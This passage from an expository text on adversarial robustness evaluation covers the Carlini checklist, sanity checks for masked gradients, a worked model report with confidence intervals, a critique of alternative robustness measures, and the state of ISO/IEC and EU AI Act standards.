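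To support a claim about cost, researchers would have to measure it. They could give the same attackers the same goals with and without the defence, let them adapt to it, and record the money, time and number of attempts before the first success that a person confirms. Leaving out attackers who run out of budget before succeeding would make the defence look weaker than it is, so the results should show the share of all attackers who have succeeded at each level of spending. Beyer and colleagues likewise want papers to compare attacks at equal budgets. The contests run by Jain and colleagues come close to this design, but they count rounds instead of money and stop after 15.

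The effort an attack takes also depends on whether attackers can reuse a success. If an input keeps working and its finder shares it, other attackers don't have to repeat the search. The 67% success rate in the replay test suggests that such reuse could often work until the developer changes the model. But a provider may notice someone sending hundreds of similar requests and close the account, and a laboratory test with unlimited access would not capture this effect. A realistic test would include that monitoring and record how many legitimate users it locked out.

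## What a reliable robustness report should contain

Many of the faulty figures in earlier sections came with warning signs, or would have if the developers had reported a few more tests. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected such tests in a checklist for evaluating defences against adversarial examples. They included each item because they knew of several faulty evaluations it would have exposed.

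### A claim that someone could refute

The checklist begins with the threat model. Without one, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute. For example, "Our defence resists adversarial examples" is false for every defence, because an attacker with no limits can replace the picture with a different one. Developers should also justify the norm and budget they choose, and those who say they want to stop real attackers should describe a plausible attacker.

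A written threat model also prevents developers from narrowing a claim after someone refutes it, as SABRE's developers did.

A report should give clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary images, next to the robustness figure, because a defence that lowers clean accuracy may do more harm than good where attacks are rare. Suppose a defence raises accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 45% but lowers clean accuracy by 5 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces overall harm only when more than one input in ten is an attack.

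### Attacks on the whole defence

A reliable report should include an adaptive attack on the complete defence, using a loss that matches how the defence chooses an answer. This requirement rules out attacks that skip a component, as in the test of the denoising network, or that optimise for the wrong goal, as in the test of the dummy-class defence.

Carlini and colleagues warn against filling a report with nearly identical attacks. PGD, for example, differs from the older BIM mainly in starting from a random point, so running both adds little. They prefer a short table of different attacks, each tuned to the defence. At least one should work without gradients, and one should use only the predicted class, since a defence has fewer ways to obstruct such an attack by accident. Developers should not rely on an attack for testing if they also used it in training, because the model may have learned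 to resist only that attack.

Switching off parts of the defence can show whether the attack works. With a randomised defence, the tester first fixes the random choices at one value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the tester gradually restores the randomness and watches the success rate fall. The tester can also remove every part that is supposed to provide robustness and attack what remains. If the remaining model still looks robust, some part of it is obstructing the attack.

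### Checks with a known answer

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Sanity checks that look for these results can test the attack even when the defence's robustness is unknown.

| Change to the test | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attack steps | Accuracy levels off | The attack stopped too early | Ensemble trained to disagree: 20% after 50 steps, 10% after 250 |
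| A larger ε | Accuracy never rises | The attack is faulty | DEEPSEC: an attacker did worse at 0.6 than at 0.2 |
| A very large ε | Accuracy falls to chance | The search is stuck | Error-correcting output codes: nearly 40% at 0.5 |
| No gradients | The attack does less damage | Masked gradients | k-winners-take-all: 20.4% under Square Attack, 32.3% under the best gradient attack |
| Images made on another model | They do less damage | Masked gradients | Oscillator network: 70.59%, against 76.10% under PGD |

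The last two checks work because an attacker who knows everything about a model can also use any method that requires less knowledge. Carlini and colleagues want testers to compare these attacks image by image, since an average can hide images on which only the supposedly weaker attack succeeds.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but an attack on one defence needed a million. Few attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so developers cannot justify a short attack by saying that their threat model limits the number of steps. Attacks without gradients often need over 100,000 queries, far more than the 5,000 that Square Attack makes in AutoAttack.

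Each check catches only certain faults. An attack stuck at its starting point gives the same accuracy after 100 steps as after 200, so it passes the doubling test. PGD would get stuck this way on the invented rounding defence from earlier sections. Testing with a budget large enough to turn the image grey would expose the problem, because the stuck attack would still fail.

A plot of accuracy against ε covers both budget checks if it extends far enough for accuracy to reach zero. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change produce the whole curve in one run, whereas PGD needs either a separate run for each budget or a search, for each image, for the smallest budget at which it fools the model.

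### Results that others can reuse

Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the most effective attack on it, for the reasons given in the earlier ten-image example. This also avoids conclusions such as "A is more robust than B against attack X, but B is more robust against attack Y", which are useless if one of the attacks is weak. If developers publish the outcome for every image, a later researcher can add a new attack's results to the old ones and compare two defences on the same images.

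The report should list every attack's settings and explain how the developers chose them, which shows how much they adapted the attack to the defence. Comparisons with older defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for them. If a paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. The developers of the oscillator network broke this rule by comparing their results with DiffPure's original figure.

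Code and trained models expose errors that no description would show, such as the single line that disabled the attack on SABRE. The released model should be the one the developers tested. Carlini and colleagues also ask for an installation guide and a one-line command that runs the full defence on one image, because developers often write only fast code for testing many images at once, which is harder for an outsider to understand. The installation guide is very important because so few published defences ran for AutoAdvExBench.

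### What the checklist leaves out

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, while Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the strongest at the time, does not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues tell readers not to use the list to decide whether an evaluation is good enough. The list covers errors that were common in February 2019, and they expected later errors to be different. The faulty gradient code in tests of diffusion purification was one of these later errors.

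The most useful addition since then is evidence that the attack finds adversarial examples when they exist. The checklist already suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and the binarization test made this a routine procedure. Zimmermann and colleagues also want readers to assume a defence is not robust until its developers give convincing evidence that it is.

The checklist has no item on sampling error, so a report should add a confidence interval, and a paired test if it compares defences. It should also include an attack by people who did not build the defence. Carlini and colleagues thought such re-testing would remain valuable even if every developer followed all their advice. They counted only one paper re-testing older defences for every ten proposing new ones.

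### Is accuracy too narrow a measure?

Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, give a different explanation for the many broken defences. They argue that tests based on accuracy and attack success rate miss weaknesses that attackers soon find, because both measures depend only on a model's final answers. They propose 23 measures. Six describe the test images, including how visible the changes are and how much of each neuron's normal range the images cover. The other 17 describe the model, including its accuracy under attack and under ordinary damage such as blur or snow, its confidence, its distance from the decision boundary, and how much its internal values shift under attack.

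They are right that accuracy omits things users may care about. A system that sends uncertain cases to a person is safer if its wrong answers come with low confidence, and a self-driving car has to cope with snow whether or not anyone attacks it. But an additional measure of robustness should at least give the right result in clear cases, and one of their main measures, empirical boundary distance (EBD), does not. For each image, EBD is the shortest distance at which the prediction changes along any of up to 1,000 random directions. A larger value is supposed to mean a stronger model. The table compares EBD with accuracy under AutoAttack for an undefended network and for networks trained with adversarial training or one of three variants of it.

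| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 EBD | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet EBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 3.5 | 0.0% | 35.2 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 34.5% | 9.3 | 0.2% | 18.1 |
| TRADES | 35.5% | 9.0 | 0.1% | 26.1 |
| ALP | 37.7% | 9.1 | 0.0% | 45.2 |
| AWP | 50.3% | 10.0 | not tested | not tested |

On ImageNet, the undefended network has a larger EBD than two of the adversarially trained networks, and the model with the largest EBD has no measurable robustness. EBD is measured along random directions, which are a poor guide to the worst direction, and Guo and colleagues themselves recommend it for judging resistance to random noise. In their CIFAR-10 results, AWP has both the highest accuracy under attack and the largest EBD, although they argue that accuracy hides a weakness because TRADES has the highest accuracy but not the largest EBD.

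Guo and colleagues did not test whether developers could game the measures, but several look easy to manipulate:

- **Confidence.** Suppose an attacked image gives logits of 5 for a wrong class, 3 for the true class and 1 for a third. The model gives the wrong class a probability of 87%. If the developer divides all logits by 10, this drops to 40%, although every prediction stays the same.
- **Shift in internal values.** In a network that sets negative values to zero, a developer can divide one layer's outputs by 10 and multiply the next layer's weights by 10. The network computes the same function, but the measured shift in that layer is ten times smaller.
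- **Steps to the boundary.** A second version of EBD counts how many small attack steps it takes to change the prediction. A defence that masks gradients makes the attack stall and so raises its own score.

The measures also do not distinguish a strong attack from a weak one. For the AWP network on CIFAR-10, images made by FGSM, the weaker attack, covered 83.0% of the neurons' normal range, and images made by PGD covered 83.2%. Most of the other measures are calculated from attack images, so a poor attack distorts them as it distorts accuracy.

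Following the 2019 checklist would even have exposed an oddity in these results. All five CIFAR-10 models have 0.0% accuracy under the Boundary Attack, including the one with 50.3% under AutoAttack. The Boundary Attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds, and probably nobody limited the size of that change. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the size of the changes for an attack without a limit, because its success rate should always be 100%.

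### A model report

An invented CIFAR-10 defence shows how to use these pieces together. It applies a steep, step-like curve to push every colour value towards the nearest of 16 levels, then passes the image to an adversarially trained network. Between the steps, the curve is so flat that its slope usually rounds to zero. A typical paper might summarise the result in one line: "Our defence achieves 68.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255."

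A full report would first state the threat model, such as an attacker who knows the whole defence, wants any wrong answer and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The developers would test 1,000 randomly chosen images and write down the result they expect from each test before running it.

| Line | Test | Accuracy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No attack | 84.0% | |
| 2 | 10,000 random changes per image | 82.6% | Higher than lines 3 to 9 |
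| 3 | FGSM | 70.3% | Higher than line 4 |
| 4 | PGD, 20 steps | 68.1% | Lower than line 3 |
| 5 | PGD, 40 steps | 68.0% | Close to line 4 |
| 6 | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 55.2% | Higher than line 5 |
| 7 | Images made on the network without the curve | 50.7% | Higher than line 5 |
| 8 | PGD with BPDA, 100 steps, five random starts | 46.3% | Lower than lines 2 to 7 |
| 9 | An outside team's attack | 46.0% | Close to line 8 |
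| 10 | Worst case per image, lines 2 to 9 | 45.1% | No higher than any line above |
| 11 | Worst case for the network without the curve | 45.6% | Lower than line 10 if the curve helps |

Line 6 shows that the gradient is masked. An attack that sees only the model's scores lowers accuracy by 13 points more than PGD, which has full access to the model, so PGD must be missing adversarial examples. Line 7 confirms this. Lines 3 to 5 show no sign of the problem, and a paper that stopped at line 5 would look careful. In line 8, BPDA gives the attacker a useful gradient.

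Accuracy at other budgets gives a second warning:

| ε (out of 255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 84.0% | 75.2% | 68.1% | 60.4% | 52.7% | 38.9% |
| PGD with BPDA | 84.0% | 66.8% | 46.3% | 14.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy should be no better than chance at 128/255, about half the range. The steady fall in the first row may therefore look more reassuring than it is, as it did to the error-correcting-code defence's developers.

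The report would also include a binarization test. The attack in line 8 might pass by finding 98% of the planted examples, while the 20-step attack might fail by finding only 38%. Random guessing would find 6%.

An accuracy of 45.1% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 42.0% to 48.2%. To compare lines 10 and 11, the developers count the images on which exactly one of the two models is right. If only the full defence is right on 20 images and only the plain network is right on 25, McNemar's test gives (25 − 20)²/(25 + 20), or about 0.6, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

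The known attacks reduce accuracy to 45.1%, but the true robust accuracy may be lower. The curve adds no measurable robustness.

### What official standards require

Official standards could make such reports compulsory, but most ask for robustness without specifying how to test it. The main international series is 24029, published jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC (2021) gives an overview of existing methods. ISO/IEC (2023) adds guidance on mathematical methods for proving robustness, which may produce a proof, a counterexample or no result. A draft third part, ISO/IEC (2025), covers statistical tests. By June 2026, voting on the draft had closed, but ISO/IEC still listed the standard as under development.

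The draft requires an organisation to describe the conditions its system will face, set thresholds in advance and justify them. Its two-sentence section on measuring adversarial robustness defines the measure as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and lists FGSM and PGD among the methods that testers can use. The section sets no norm, budget, number of steps or pass mark, and the result can depend on which attack the tester chooses. With a threshold of 50%, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would pass under FGSM, where its accuracy is 56.1%, but fail under AutoAttack, where its accuracy is 44.0%.

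Some of the draft's other measures could give less robust models better scores. One counts a smaller drop in performance under difficult conditions as greater robustness. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell by 31.6 points for the adversarially trained teacher and by 17.0 for the student trained for provability. The student would look more robust, although it classified fewer attacked images correctly. The draft also treats confident predictions as a sign of robustness, but defensive distillation produced extremely confident networks that attackers fooled almost every time.

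The draft is better on deployment because it recommends retesting when the arithmetic or software changes. Retesting would detect a network like the one Szász and colleagues built to fail at a different precision.

The US standards agency NIST has a report on attacks and defences, NIST AI 100-2. It provides a taxonomy and common terms but does not set a required test.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15 gives no metrics or thresholds and leaves the detail to European standards. Once the EU cites one of these standards in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the requirements it covers.

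The draft European cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples. CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in January 2027. It comes closest to a test procedure, with sections on the choice of relevant attacks, test design, the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria. But its introduction lets a provider replace techniques that are not "reasonably attainable" with others, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation.

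The separate standard on robustness is further behind. An earlier draft, recorded in Serbia as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), covered accuracy and robustness together. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list of major standards, gave the same number to a standard on transparency and included no part on robustness. DIN, the German standards body, then recorded a new project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 5: Robustness, with a start date of 4 August 2026. The committee has therefore probably moved robustness into a separate document. Meanwhile, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a guide that is not legally binding.

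According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the law's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL says the delay gives standards bodies and authorities time to prepare.

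Tamponi and colleagues give a good reason for not imposing one universal test. Resistance to attackers is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus, and the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the harm an error could do. They propose general standards, more specific ones for each field, and a shared collection of tests that developers can update. Their argument applies to attack budgets and pass marks but hardly to sanity checks. An attack that does less damage with a larger budget is faulty in any field, so a general standard could require sanity checks without prescribing a threat model.

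### Objections to checklists

A full report takes more work than a one-line claim, though a small classifier needs only modest computing. Lines 1 to 8 of the model report and the second table take about 20,000 passes through the network per image, or 20 million for 1,000 images. At 5,000 passes a second, this takes a little over an hour. A defence that runs 100 times more slowly would need almost five days, which may be too much for a small group.

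However, most of the sanity checks work on far fewer images. If Square Attack fools the model on even one image where PGD failed, PGD has missed an adversarial example, and showing this requires no confidence interval. Developers of slow defences could run the checks on 50 images and start the full test only after the attack passes. Designing an adaptive attack takes skilled people much longer, and a checklist cannot reduce that time.

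A more serious objection is that developers will meet these requirements as a formality and learn nothing, as many did with adaptive attacks. The papers on the error-correcting-code defence and SABRE even reported impossibly high accuracy at ε = 0.5 without treating it as a failure. Writing the expected result beside each figure, as in the model report, would make such a result harder to overlook.

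Even that would not stop a developer from adjusting a defence until it passes. If line 6 reveals masked gradients, the developer could fix the attack, but could also change the defence until Square Attack fails too. As with tests by AI agents, reviewers can respond with an attack that the developers have not seen.

Developers also find it hard to attack a defence they have spent months building. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself, and ask developers to try as hard as possible to break a defence once they have finished it. The record since 2019 suggests that this advice alone changed little. Outside attackers do not have this problem, but they may want a dramatic result, and they make mistakes too, as Zhang and colleagues did when their first attack exceeded the budget. Outsiders should therefore publish their adversarial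 images so that the developers can check the size of each change and run the images through the defence.

Conferences would also have to accept less impressive results. The one-line version of the invented report gives the defence's robust accuracy as 68.1%, while the full version shows that the new component has no effect. Developers have little reason to write the full version as long as reviewers prefer the one-line version.
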